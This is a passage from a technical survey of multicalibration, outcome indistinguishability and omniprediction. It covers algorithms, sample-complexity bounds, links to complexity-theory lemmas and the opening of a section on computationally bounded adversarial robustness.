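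5. Replace p(x) with p(x) + Δ·δ(x), moving any value below 0 up to 0 and any value above 1 down to 1. Return to step 2.

The correction goes in the right direction because Δ is the average of δ(x)(p*(x) − p(x)) over the population. For a given x, this product is how much the probability that D outputs 1 changes when the probability of outcome 1 changes from p(x) to p*(x). Nobody knows p*, but the average of δ(x)(y − p(x)) over recorded cases estimates Δ.

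The earlier predictor assigns 0.4 to everyone, but the true rates are 0.6 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The test "in A and outcome 1" has Δ = 0.10, so the first update raises the prediction in A to 0.5. The test "in B and outcome 1" has Δ = −0.10, so the next update lowers the prediction in B to 0.3. Both tests now have an advantage of 0.05. If ε is 0.05 and the class contains only these two tests, the algorithm stops, although the predictions in each group are still off by 0.1.

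### Why the updates come to an end

Correcting the predictions for one group can spoil them for another group that overlaps with it, so it is not obvious that the algorithm ever stops. The proof follows one number, the average squared distance between the predictor and Nature's probabilities:

φ(p) = E[(p*(x) − p(x))²]

An update with a test whose signed advantage is Δ lowers this number by

2Δ·E[δ(x)(p*(x) − p(x))] − Δ²·E[δ(x)²] = 2Δ² − Δ²·E[δ(x)²] ≥ Δ² > ε²

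The equality holds because the first average is Δ, and the next step holds because δ(x)² is at most 1. Moving values back into the range from 0 to 1 brings them closer to p*, which lies in that range.

φ starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/ε² updates, or 400 for ε = 0.05. If the first predictor assigns 1/2 to everyone, φ starts at no more than 1/4, so 100 updates are enough. Dwork and colleagues take steps half as long, which guarantees a drop in φ of only 3ε²/4 per update, so their bound is slightly larger.

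The final predictor may still be far from p*. If Nature is deterministic but no test in the class can distinguish its outcomes from fair coin flips, the algorithm can stop with a prediction of 1/2 for everyone, and φ is then still 1/4.

The expected squared error on real outcomes equals φ plus a term that does not depend on the predictor, so each update also reduces this error. One can therefore start from an existing model and correct it without losing accuracy, except for a small loss from the rounding that multicalibration requires. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that for any set of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has an expected squared error within 6α of the best one in the set.

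### The predictor can be much simpler than Nature

The finished predictor is the starting predictor plus at most 1/ε² corrections. Each correction runs one test twice, once with outcome 1 and once with outcome 0, so for ε = 0.05 a prediction takes at most 800 test runs and some arithmetic. Dwork and colleagues proved that if circuits of size s can compute the tests, a circuit of size on the order of s/ε² can compute the predictor.

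This bound does not depend on p*. Even if Nature's probabilities follow a rule too complicated for any computer to evaluate, there is a predictor of this size that no test in the class can distinguish from Nature. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that their procedure for multiaccuracy restates a 2009 proof from complexity theory. That proof shows that every high-entropy distribution has an efficiently samplable counterpart with the same entropy that small circuits cannot distinguish from it.

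The bound applies to tests that are given at most the individual, the outcome and the prediction. A predictor may have to be far larger to pass tests that can also query it or are given its code.

### Finding a failed test is a learning problem

The search takes the most computation. An auditor can run through a thousand tests, but groups defined by combinations of attributes quickly become too numerous. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so an auditor who checks one attribute at a time finds nothing wrong. With d protected attributes there are 2ᵈ combinations. The amount of data needed to check them all grows only in proportion to d, but checking them one by one takes time exponential in d.

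A faster search would have to exploit some structure in the class. Since Δ is the average of δ(x)(y − p(x)), a test with a large advantage predicts the predictor's errors better than chance. Finding one is an instance of weak agnostic learning, in which a learning algorithm receives labelled examples that some rule in a class gets right noticeably more than half the time. The algorithm must find a rule that also beats chance, though perhaps by less. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to fit the labels perfectly.

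Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that an efficient weak agnostic learner for a class gives an efficient algorithm for multicalibration on that class. The algorithm can use the rule the learner finds to correct the predictor, even if that rule lies outside the class.

They also proved the converse, that anyone who can train multicalibrated predictors quickly can solve the learning problem quickly. Suppose some rule in the class gets 60% of a set of labels right, and someone has trained a multicalibrated predictor of those labels. Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, so the rule must also match nearly 60% of labels simulated from the predictor, which means the predictions can't all be close to 1/2. The predictor is also calibrated, so guessing 1 whenever the prediction is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise, gets at least nearly 60% of the real labels right.

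Kearns and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for auditing two other fairness criteria, equal acceptance rates and equal false positive rates. Under standard hardness assumptions, this implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can always solve the auditing problem, even for groups defined by simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. For multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, the running time must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

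Pseudorandom functions show why a test that the predictor fails can be hard to find. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with its secret key, but without the key its values look like coin tosses to any efficient observer. Suppose one of these functions determines the outcomes, and the class contains, for every possible key, the test "the function with this key gives 1 on x, and the outcome is 1." Against a predictor that assigns 1/2 to every x, the test with the right key has an advantage of about 1/4. No efficient auditor can find that test, because finding it would distinguish the function from coin tosses.

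An auditor therefore faces the same computational limit as a learner. An auditor that searches a rich class and finds no successful test may have missed one. But these are worst-case results, and Kearns and colleagues point out that the equivalence between learning and auditing holds separately for each data distribution. If a standard method such as boosting or logistic regression solves the learning problem on a particular dataset, it can also solve the auditing problem there.

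### How much data the method needs

In each round, the algorithm has to estimate every test's advantage to within about ε, which takes on the order of log N/ε² records for N tests. The predictor in the second round depends on the data from the first, so reusing those data can make its predictions look better or worse than they are. Drawing fresh data for each round avoids this, but there can be up to 1/ε² rounds, so the total rises to about log N/ε⁴. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues saved some data by using differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result.

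If the class of tests is infinite, log N is infinite too and can't bound the amount of data needed. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) shows that, for tests that use only the individual and the outcome, the fat-shattering dimension of the class determines how much data is needed when nothing is known about Nature or the population. This dimension is the size of the largest set of individuals on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of high and low values, with a fixed margin between high and low. A class with a large dimension can test a predictor for many unrelated errors, and ruling them all out takes more data.

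Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of data needed. Hu and colleagues describe a population with two halves, where the learner already knows that the outcome never occurs in the first half. The learner needs no data if the tests examine only the first half, but has to learn everything about the second half if they examine only that one. The two test classes are equally complex, so the amount of data needed depends on how the tests relate to what the learner already knows. When the learner knows the population and a class of predictors that contains p*, the relevant quantity is metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of tests needed to approximate every test in the test class. Two tests count as close if no predictor in the known class makes them behave very differently.

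### The best possible rates

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settled how much data multicalibration needs at a minimum when error is measured by expected calibration error (ECE) within each group. To reach error ε, the number of samples has to grow as 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors. For calibration alone, 1/ε² samples are enough, because one can estimate the population average and predict it for everyone.

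The proof constructs a hard case with about 1/ε types of individuals, ordered so that their true probabilities p* rise by unknown steps. A number of groups that grows only as a power of log(1/ε) is enough to force any multicalibrated predictor close to p* on average. The learner must then estimate about 1/ε separate probabilities to within about ε, and each takes about 1/ε² samples, for a total of about 1/ε³. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, 1/ε² samples are enough, because the groups divide the population into a fixed number of cells and the learner can estimate the average outcome in each. Measuring error by averaging squared calibration errors instead of absolute ones also lowers the exponent, from 3 to 3/2.

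The algorithms that reached the 1/ε³ rate produced randomised predictors, which can give two identical people different predictions. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, proved that deterministic predictors can reach the same rate. The best earlier rate for deterministic predictors was about 1/ε⁶.

A calibrated randomised predictor can lose its calibration if its coins are tossed once and the results kept. Noarov and Roth consider two equally common types of individual, one of which always has outcome 0 and the other always 1. For the first type, a randomised predictor predicts 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. For the second type, it predicts 2/3 with probability 2/3, and 1/3 otherwise. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, because the outcome is 1 for a third of the individuals who receive the prediction 1/3 and for two thirds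 of those who receive 2/3. But any fixed choice of 1/3 or 2/3 for each type has an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 1/6.

Their algorithm first uses part of the data to find an interval that should contain each individual's true probability. The interval is narrow for types that appear often and runs from 0 to 1 for types that appear rarely or not at all. The algorithm then trains a randomised predictor whose values must stay near these intervals, and fixes its coin tosses. Fixing them changes little for common types, because their intervals are narrow, and the errors for rare types mostly cancel out.

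For a finite list of N tests, the same approach gives a deterministic predictor that satisfies OI from about log N/ε² samples. This bound helps explain the rate for multicalibration. Measuring ECE within a group requires a test for every pattern of plus and minus signs over about 1/ε predicted values. There are about 2^(1/ε) such tests, and the logarithm of that number contributes the extra factor of 1/ε.

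Predictions that consist of more numbers need more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives an upper bound on the amount of data that grows as (1/ε)^(k + 2) when a prediction consists of k numbers, such as a mean and a variance. The table compares the rates without constants or logarithmic factors, so its last column shows relative sizes rather than recommended amounts of data.

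| Guarantee | Samples | For ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 1/ε⁷ | 1.28 billion |
| Multicalibration, best deterministic predictor before Noarov and Roth | 1/ε⁶ | 64 million |
| Multicalibration, optimal rate, randomised or deterministic | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration for predictions of two numbers (upper bound) | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |

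None of these results removes the computational obstacle. An algorithm that needs few samples may still take too long to search a rich class.

### Gradient boosting

Most multicalibration algorithms sort predictions into buckets in every round and correct each bucket separately. Narrow buckets contain too few cases for reliable estimates, while wide ones distort the predictions. Multicalibration gradient boosting avoids this problem by training an ensemble of small decision trees in each round, with the current prediction as an additional input. The trees can then find regions where the predictor is miscalibrated, so the method doesn't need a list of groups. Companies already use it at web scale, but until 2026 nobody had proved that its rounds converge.

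Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that multicalibration gradient boosting converges. After each round, the errors are uncorrelated with the trees, as long as the trees take the previous round's predictions as input. If the predictions barely change between rounds, the errors must also be nearly uncorrelated with trees that take the new predictions, so the predictor is nearly multicalibrated. The smallest change over T rounds and the multicalibration error on the training data both shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds. For squared loss, convergence is much faster if the trees' outputs vary smoothly with the prediction, but ordinary trees fit this assumption poorly because they split at sharp thresholds.

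The guarantee for new data is weaker. Under further conditions, Haimovich and colleagues bound the error by about (m/n)^(1/6), where n is the number of samples and m is the number of possible trees or other simple functions that the method can combine. Halving this bound requires 64 times as much data. Too many rounds can overfit the training data, so they recommend stopping early, based on results on held-out data.

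In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) asked what the functions trained in each round must be able to express. If they can add any multiple of a test function to the current prediction, the final predictor is multiaccurate. If they can also make this change only where the current prediction falls in a chosen interval, the final predictor is multicalibrated after one rounding at the end. The rounding is necessary in general because ECE is as unstable here as in the rain example. Their guarantee holds for the worst test in the class, whereas by their account the earlier analysis by Haimovich and colleagues covered only the average over tests. The method does not necessarily need less data than standard boosting, since more expressive functions take more data to learn.

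### When ordinary training is enough

Most models are trained to minimise a loss, without any search for tests they fail. Squared loss and log loss are proper, meaning that the expected loss in each case is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Minimising a proper loss over all possible predictors therefore gives the true probabilities p*, which pass every test. In practice, models are chosen from a limited family of predictors, and the best one in the family may not even be calibrated.

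Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. Half of the cases have outcome 0 and a measurement x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have outcome 1 and x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is 1/2 when x is between −1 and 1, but the fitted curve rises through this range, so most of its predictions there are wrong. Predicting 1/2 for every case would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss than the fitted curve.

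A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no recoding of its predictions lowers its expected loss. For example, if the outcome occurs in 30% of cases with prediction 0.4, changing that prediction to 0.3 lowers the loss. For approximate calibration, it is enough to consider recodings whose adjustment changes no faster than the prediction. If none of these lowers the squared loss by more than 0.0025, the smooth calibration error is at most √0.0025 = 0.05. A large neural network can do such a recoding with a few extra layers, so a network trained until no easy improvement remains should be roughly calibrated. This is a heuristic explanation of why many modern networks are well calibrated. The explanation requires a low loss on new data, which earlier image classifiers often lacked because they had fitted small training sets too closely. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees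 Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) proves a calibration guarantee for training with a standard penalty on model complexity.

Multicalibration requires a larger family of predictors. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, consider predictors that are networks with n nodes and tests that a network with k nodes can compute. If one of these tests exposes an error of γ in a predictor, an update like the one in the audit-and-update algorithm lowers the squared loss by at least γ². The updated predictor is a network with only k + 2 more nodes. So if adding k + 2 nodes cannot lower the best achievable loss by more than γ², none of these tests can expose an error larger than γ in the n-node network with the lowest loss.

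The best loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so it can drop by more than γ² at no more than (k + 2)/γ² sizes n. For k = 100 and γ = 0.05, that is at most 40,800 sizes, or about 4% of the sizes up to a million nodes. At all the remaining sizes, the network with the lowest squared loss is multicalibrated to within 0.05. Adding a small penalty for each node avoids the sizes where this can fail.

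The theorem assumes that training finds a network with nearly the lowest possible loss on the whole population. It does not show that standard training methods find such a network, or how much data they would need, and the researchers warn against concluding that fairness requires no extra effort.

*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) replaced this assumption with one that is easier to check. Its method takes an existing predictor and minimises squared loss once over an ensemble of two-level decision trees, which can split on the original prediction and on group membership. If running the procedure again would lower the loss by at most a, and rounding the predictions raises it by at most b, the multicalibration error is at most √(a + b). The condition on a held in all the paper's experiments. Ordinary training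 alone often failed to give multicalibration in those experiments. But correcting a model takes data that could have been used to train it. Hansen and colleagues found in 2024 that on some benchmarks, training on all the data and applying standard calibration methods gave better multicalibration than setting some aside for a separate correction.

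## What can be proved once a predictor passes?

A predictor that passes every test in a class may still be far from Nature's probabilities, but passing has provable consequences. Most proofs start with a statement that is easy to verify for simulated outcomes, then show that if it failed for real outcomes, some test in the class would detect the difference.

### One predictor for many decisions

A loss function ℓ(y, t) measures how bad action t is when the outcome is y. The best action depends on the loss. If y is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, the best action is 0.3 under squared loss, (y − t)², but 0 under absolute loss, |y − t|. A model trained for one loss may therefore be useless to someone with another.

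Parikshit Gopalan and co-authors proposed a remedy in *Omnipredictors* (2021), which is to train one predictor and let each user turn its predictions into actions. Let k_ℓ(v) be the action with the lowest expected loss when the outcome has probability v. Given a family of losses and a benchmark class of decision rules c, a predictor p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in the family and every rule c in the class,

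E[ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε

The best rule may differ from loss to loss, but p stays the same, and users need no further data or training. Nature's p* is always an omnipredictor, so the hard part is learning one efficiently. Gopalan and co-authors showed that multicalibration for the benchmark class is enough when the losses are convex and do not change too fast with the action.

The link becomes clear if one builds the tests from the losses. For each loss ℓ and rule c, take the test

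u(x, y, v) = ℓ(y, c(x)) − ℓ(y, k_ℓ(v))

The distinguisher outputs how much more the rule c loses than someone who acts on the prediction v. Because this output is not limited to 0 and 1, the advantage is the difference between its averages on real and simulated outcomes. The average on simulated outcomes cannot be negative, because those outcomes have probability p(x) and k_ℓ(p(x)) is the best response to that probability. If the average changes by at most α when real outcomes replace simulated ones, it is at least −α on real outcomes, so acting on the predictions loses at most α more on average than following c. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) introduced loss outcome indistinguishability, or loss OI, which requires this bound on the change for every loss and rule.

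In the earlier population, groups A and B each make up half and have true rates of 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose the predictor assigns 0.4 to everyone. Under absolute loss, its users choose action 0 for everyone and lose 0.4 on average, while the rule "1 in A, 0 in B" loses only 0.3. On simulated outcomes, the rule would lose 0.5 and the users 0.4. The predictor fails the test because the rule's loss minus the users' loss averages 0.1 on simulated outcomes but −0.1 on real ones.

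For a fixed action t, replacing simulated outcomes with real ones changes the expected loss by the average of (y − p(x)) · (ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t)). If t is the user's own action, the second factor depends only on the prediction, so the change is a weighted calibration error. If t is c(x), the second factor depends only on the individual, so the change is a multiaccuracy error. Calibration and multiaccuracy together, called calibrated multiaccuracy, therefore give loss OI. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* describes an algorithm that alternates between fitting the predictor for multiaccuracy and recalibrating it. The algorithm needs not much more running time or data than multiaccuracy alone.

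Calibrated multiaccuracy allows large errors within groups. For example, the earlier predictor that assigned 0.8 and 0.4 to the two halves of both A and B was calibrated and multiaccurate, although every prediction was off by 0.2 within its group. Under absolute loss, its users lose 0.3 on average, while the best rule based on group membership alone loses 0.4. But a rule that uses both group membership and the predicted value can treat people in A with prediction 0.4 as likely cases, and loses only 0.25. Swap omniprediction is the stronger guarantee that users do almost as well as they would with any such rule. Casacuberta and colleagues report that earlier work proved it equivalent to multicalibration, up to polynomial changes in the tolerance.

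### Good decisions without a correct average

Nearly every known way to build an omnipredictor makes it multicalibrated, or at least calibrated and multiaccurate. In October 2026, Casacuberta and colleagues proved that omniprediction requires neither, and does not even require the average prediction to match the average outcome.

Their proof starts from the fact that moving a prediction towards the true probability never increases the expected loss of someone who acts on it. So if q is an omnipredictor, any predictor that lies between q and p* for every individual is one too. Suppose each individual is a string of random bits, the outcome is 1 when the number of ones is odd, and each benchmark rule looks at a single bit. One bit carries no information about the outcome, so predicting 1/2 for everyone is multicalibrated and therefore an omnipredictor. Raising the prediction to 1 for every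 individual whose outcome is 1, and leaving it at 1/2 for the rest, gives a predictor that lies between the old one and p*, so it is still an omnipredictor. But its average prediction is 0.75, while the outcome is 1 only half the time. A hospital that acted on each prediction separately would do at least as well as with any benchmark rule, but if it added up the predictions to plan its beds, it would prepare for 50% more cases than occur.

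The same construction works whenever some yes-or-no function is so hard that no benchmark rule predicts it noticeably better than chance. A counting argument shows that such functions exist for most classes of interest. If the omnipredictor must be efficient to compute, the argument needs an unproved hardness assumption, though a weaker one than cryptography uses.

Casacuberta and colleagues proved that loss OI, by contrast, implies a form of calibrated multiaccuracy, so the two are equivalent in power. They assume that the benchmark class includes the constant rules and that each loss has a neutral action, whose loss is the same for every outcome. Under squared loss, for example, action 1/2 always has loss 1/4. When the rival rule is the neutral action, its loss is the same on real and simulated outcomes, so the test can detect only a difference in the user's own loss between the two. Loss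 OI with tolerance α therefore limits that difference to α, which is the calibration condition. The loss of any other rival rule can then differ by at most 2α, which is the multiaccuracy condition. Both conditions cover only the weights and functions that the chosen losses produce, so this calibration can be much weaker than a small expected calibration error.

| Guarantee | Condition that is enough | Is the condition necessary? |
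|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction: no benchmark rule does much better | Calibrated multiaccuracy | No, and even the average prediction can be wrong |
| Loss OI: comparisons with benchmark rules also come out as the predictor implies | Calibrated multiaccuracy | Yes |
| Swap omniprediction: no rival does much better by switching rules with the prediction | Multicalibration | Yes |

Someone who needs only good decisions can therefore accept predictors that would fail a calibration audit. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that current algorithms, which mostly aim for loss OI, may achieve more than omniprediction requires. The data requirements are already modest. Noarov and Roth proved a bound of about log N/ε² records for a finite list of N tests, and it also applies to omniprediction if the tests represent the losses and benchmark rules well enough. The bound for an earlier deterministic construction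 had a term that grows as 1/ε¹⁰, which is about ten trillion at ε = 0.05, compared with 400 for 1/ε².

### Multiaccuracy alone

Without calibration, a multiaccurate predictor may be no better than a coin toss. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* gives an example in which each individual is a list of n random bits, the outcome is the last bit, and the tests may use only the number of ones in the list. Tests that ignore the order of the bits cannot distinguish the first bit from the last, so a predictor that copies the first bit is perfectly multiaccurate. But the two bits are independent, so this predictor is right only half the time, and no recoding of its predictions can help. A majority vote of all the bits, which also uses only the number of ones, is right about 54% of the time with 101 bits.

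The paper's main result, from November 2026, is that a learner can still match the best rule in the class if it can request many multiaccurate predictors. Each new predictor must be multiaccurate even among individuals for whom the earlier predictors give the same weighted average, which stops the procedure from repeatedly returning the same uninformative guess. Averaging the predictors keeps what the tests can detect and cancels the noise, and the result is both multiaccurate and calibrated. The number of requests grows as 1/ε⁵. Since the reverse reduction was already known, fooling a class of tests and predicting as well as the class are equally hard, up to polynomial factors in 1/ε.

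### When the population changes

A hospital may train a predictor on its own patients and then use it at a clinic that sees different people. Let w(x) be how many times more common individual x is at the clinic than at the hospital. If people with the same features have the same probability of the outcome in both places, then

average of (y − p(x)) at the clinic = average of w(x)(y − p(x)) at the hospital

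The right-hand side is a multiaccuracy error with w as the test function. If w never exceeds B, the class contains w/B, and the predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance ε, then its average prediction at the clinic is off by at most Bε. In 2022, Kim and co-authors called this property universal adaptability, because the same predictor works for every new population whose weights the class captures, even if nobody knows the population in advance. The usual alternative is to estimate the weights separately for each new population and reweight the data.

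Multiaccuracy is enough to get the clinic's average right, but multicalibration also keeps the predictions calibrated there. Suppose the hospital's patients are groups A and B from earlier, and the hospital uses the multiaccurate predictor that assigned 0.8 and 0.4 to the two halves of A and 0.2 to everyone in B. If 90% of the clinic's patients belong to A and the mix within each group stays the same, the average prediction is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, which is correct. If the clinic sees only the half of A with prediction 0.8, the average prediction is wrong by 0.2. The weights for this second shift depend on more than group membership, so multiaccuracy for A and B does not cover them.

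The guarantee also fails if the relation between features and outcomes changes, for instance because the clinic treats the same disease more effectively, and no test on the hospital's data can detect such a change.

### Text that bounded tests cannot tell from training data

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers train it to minimise log loss, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the token that comes next. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, asked what this training guarantees about longer passages.

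Cao and Vempala studied recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry information forward in a set of nodes. A test receives the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, which are either the real continuation or one that the model generated from the same beginning. A test's advantage is averaged over all positions in the document. The tests are recurrent networks with at most s nodes and a limited running time. Cao and Vempala proved that, with probability at least 0.9, minimising the loss gives a model against which no such test has an advantage above ε. The model needs on the order of k²(s + k)/ε⁴ nodes, regardless of document length.

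The proof resembles the earlier one for large neural networks. Suppose a test has advantage α because it flags the model's continuations more often than real ones. Multiplying the probabilities of the flagged continuations by e^(−α) and then rescaling all the probabilities lowers the loss per token by at least α²/4k, and a somewhat larger network can make this correction. So if a slightly larger network cannot lower the best achievable loss by ε²/4k, no test has an advantage above ε. As in the earlier proof, most network sizes have this property. Without needing to know the tests, the procedure picks a size at random from a long enough list and usually has to train only two models.

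This theorem also leaves open whether ordinary training finds the best network of a given size. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the relevant drop in loss is only 0.000025 per token. The loss is averaged over the whole distribution of documents, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents training would need. The bound on the model's running time is exponential because the corrected network tries every possible k-token continuation. For some texts this seems unavoidable. If each document consists of a large number followed by its prime factors, a small test can check the factors by multiplying them, but a model that always produced them would have to factor large numbers.

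A model can match its training data without being truthful. If 5% of the calculations in the training documents are wrong, a model that gets 5% wrong can be perfectly indistinguishable from them. The theorem covers only prompts drawn from the same distribution as the training documents. Even on those prompts, a model that fails completely 5% of the time gives a test an advantage of at most 0.05. The guarantee does not cover differences that show up only over more than k tokens, or those that only a larger network could detect.

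### The regularity lemma

Complexity theorists proved results of this form before the term "multiaccuracy" was in use. In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a regularity lemma, which *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) restates for circuits. By this lemma, any function g that assigns a probability to each n-bit string has a simulator h whose outcomes no circuit of size s can distinguish from those of g beyond a chosen tolerance. For a fixed tolerance, h is at most a constant factor larger than those circuits. If g is Nature and h is the predictor, this is the earlier result that small multiaccurate predictors exist.

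The name comes from graph theory. Szemerédi's regularity lemma states that any large, dense graph can be split into a limited number of parts so that the edges between most pairs of parts are spread almost as if at random. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows a close match between graph regularity and multi-group fairness when each pair of vertices is treated as an individual and the presence of an edge as the outcome. Multiaccuracy then corresponds to a weaker form of regularity due to Frieze and Kannan, and a strict version of multicalibration corresponds to Szemerédi's.

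A good pseudorandom generator fools tests much larger than itself. Dwork, Lin and colleagues showed that predictors cannot always do this, because for some functions any predictor that fools all tests of a given size must be larger than those tests. Dwork and Tankala avoided this limit by letting the predictor's size s depend on the function g. For tolerance 1/10, every yes-or-no function g has a predictor of some size s, polynomial in n, that fools all tests of size up to s¹⁰⁰, which they call a supersimulator.

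A supersimulator can be built by letting the permitted tests grow with the predictor during the audit-and-update procedure. Each correction makes the predictor larger and allows larger tests, but the number of corrections is still at most on the order of 1/ε², so the procedure stops. The bound on s is about n to the power 10³⁰⁰, so the result shows that supersimulators exist but gives no practical way to construct them. Their existence was already implicit in the work of Dwork, Kim and colleagues on tests that read the predictor's code, since such tests have to be larger than the predictor.

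### Where a hard function is hard

Suppose every circuit of a certain size gets a yes-or-no function f wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs. Each circuit might fail on different inputs, so it isn't obvious that any particular inputs are hard for all of them. Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma of 1995 shows that some are. In the sharper form that Holenstein proved in 2005, there is a set containing about a fraction 2δ of the inputs on which no somewhat smaller circuit does noticeably better than a coin toss. (The set may be weighted, so that some inputs count only in part.)

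Multicalibration gives a short proof. If p is a multicalibrated predictor of f, then among the inputs with prediction v, f is 1 in a fraction v of cases, and no test in the class can tell which. Among these inputs, we keep all those with the rarer value of f and reduce the weight of the others until both values have equal weight. A test then does no better than a coin toss on what remains, which is a fraction 2·min(v, 1 − v) of the original weight. Guessing the likelier value for each prediction is wrong in a fraction min(v, 1 − v) of cases. Since p is a fairly small circuit, this guess must be wrong at least a fraction δ of the time overall, so the total remaining weight is at least 2δ. If the prediction is 0.9 everywhere, the hard set consists of the 10% of inputs where f is 0 and one ninth of the weight of the rest, for a total of 20%.

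Dwork, Lin and colleagues note that multiaccuracy is enough for Impagliazzo's lemma. The 2024 version by Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, which uses multicalibration, also divides the inputs into a small number of pieces that an efficient circuit can recognise, and shows how hard f is on each. The rebalancing within a piece doesn't require f to be hard overall. According to Marcussen and colleagues, the same approach gives simpler and more illuminating proofs of several other basic results in complexity theory and cryptography.

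*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (November 2026) extends the lemma to functions with more than two values, where hard sets of the original kind may not exist. For example, a program that can always rule out one of ten digits but has to guess among the other nine is wrong 8/9 of the time. Yet no set of inputs makes all ten digits look equally likely, because the excluded digit never occurs.

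The paper solves this by leaving the inputs alone and adding noise to the function's values until no test in the class can tell them from random ones. The rule for adding noise, called a masking channel, may depend on the input. For a yes-or-no function with a hard set of size 2δ, randomising the values outside the set is enough, and this flips a fraction 1/2 − δ of all values on average. A function that the class can compute exactly needs half of its values flipped, and harder functions need less noise. The paper proves that the least noise needed, suitably measured, exactly equals the lowest loss that combinations of functions in the class can achieve, with a small penalty for large coefficients.

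Different losses require different measures of noise, and the best channel could differ for each. Calibration and a weighted form of multiaccuracy allow a single channel to be nearly optimal for a wide range of measures at once. This channel is the counterpart of an omnipredictor. One predictor provides both good actions for many losses and evidence that no function in the class could do much better.

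### How many samples an efficient test needs

The hybrid argument's bound of kε for k samples is often loose. The earlier examples of a slightly biased coin and a rare symbol both had a statistical distance of 0.01, but telling the sources apart took on the order of 10,000 samples in the first case and 100 in the second. Another measure, the Hellinger distance d, explains the difference:

d² = ½ · Σ (√Pr[X = v] − √Pr[Y = v])²

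An observer with unlimited computing power needs on the order of 1/d² samples. For the coins, d² is about 0.00005, which gives about 20,000 samples. For the rare symbol, d² is about 0.005, which gives about 200.

Marcussen and colleagues found the corresponding rule for efficient observers. They mix X and Y in equal parts and train a multicalibrated predictor to estimate the probability that a sample came from Y. Among samples with the same prediction, no test in the class can distinguish those from X from those from Y. They can therefore replace X and Y with two distributions, X̃ and Ỹ, that are identical within each set of samples with the same prediction and differ only in the probability of each set. No small circuit can distinguish X from X̃, or Y from Ỹ.

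The best test for telling the stand-ins apart computes the prediction for each sample, finds the ratio of that prediction's probability under Ỹ to its probability under X̃, and multiplies the ratios together. It works equally well on the original sources, because they produce each prediction exactly as often as the stand-ins do. An efficient test therefore needs on the order of 1/d² samples, where d is now the pseudo-Hellinger distance, the smallest Hellinger distance between any two such stand-ins.

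In this result, the limit on what tests can do holds for circuits of size s, but the test that reaches it has size about sk/ε⁶, plus a term that does not depend on s. The bounds also contain an error of 2kε, so ε has to be small compared with 1/k. With k = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the error is 0.02, but sk/ε⁶ is 10³³ times s. Dwork and Tankala replaced multicalibration with calibrated multiaccuracy, which reduced sk/ε⁶ to sk/ε², or 10¹³ times s. They also used supersimulators to prove a version in which the limit holds for circuits of the same size as the test that reaches it. That size depends on the two sources and can be as large as s multiplied by k raised to a power on the order of 1/ε².

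## Does robustness to adversarial inputs fit the same definition?

The guarantees so far apply to individuals drawn at random from a population, but an attacker can choose inputs to make a classifier fail. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input, such as a photograph with a few changed pixels, that a classifier gets wrong even though the correct label has not changed.

Let x be an input with correct label y, h a classifier, and b the attacker's budget, meaning the largest distance by which they may move x. The usual measure of robustness is the worst-case risk:

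Pr[some x′ within distance b of x has h(x′) ≠ y]

This definition counts x as vulnerable if a suitable x′ exists, even if nobody could find it in a realistic time. Like statistical distance, it sets no limit on the opponent's computing power. Some defences come with a proof of robustness in this sense, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that for a leading family of them, the proof typically covers only changes so small that people would not notice larger ones either.

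### A game against efficient attackers

Most ciphers have to withstand only efficient attackers. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether classifiers could benefit in the same way. They defined robustness through a game:

1. A challenger draws training data and trains a classifier h.
2. The challenger draws a fresh example (x, y) and gives it to the attacker.
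3. The attacker, who can query h and draw more examples, outputs an input x′.

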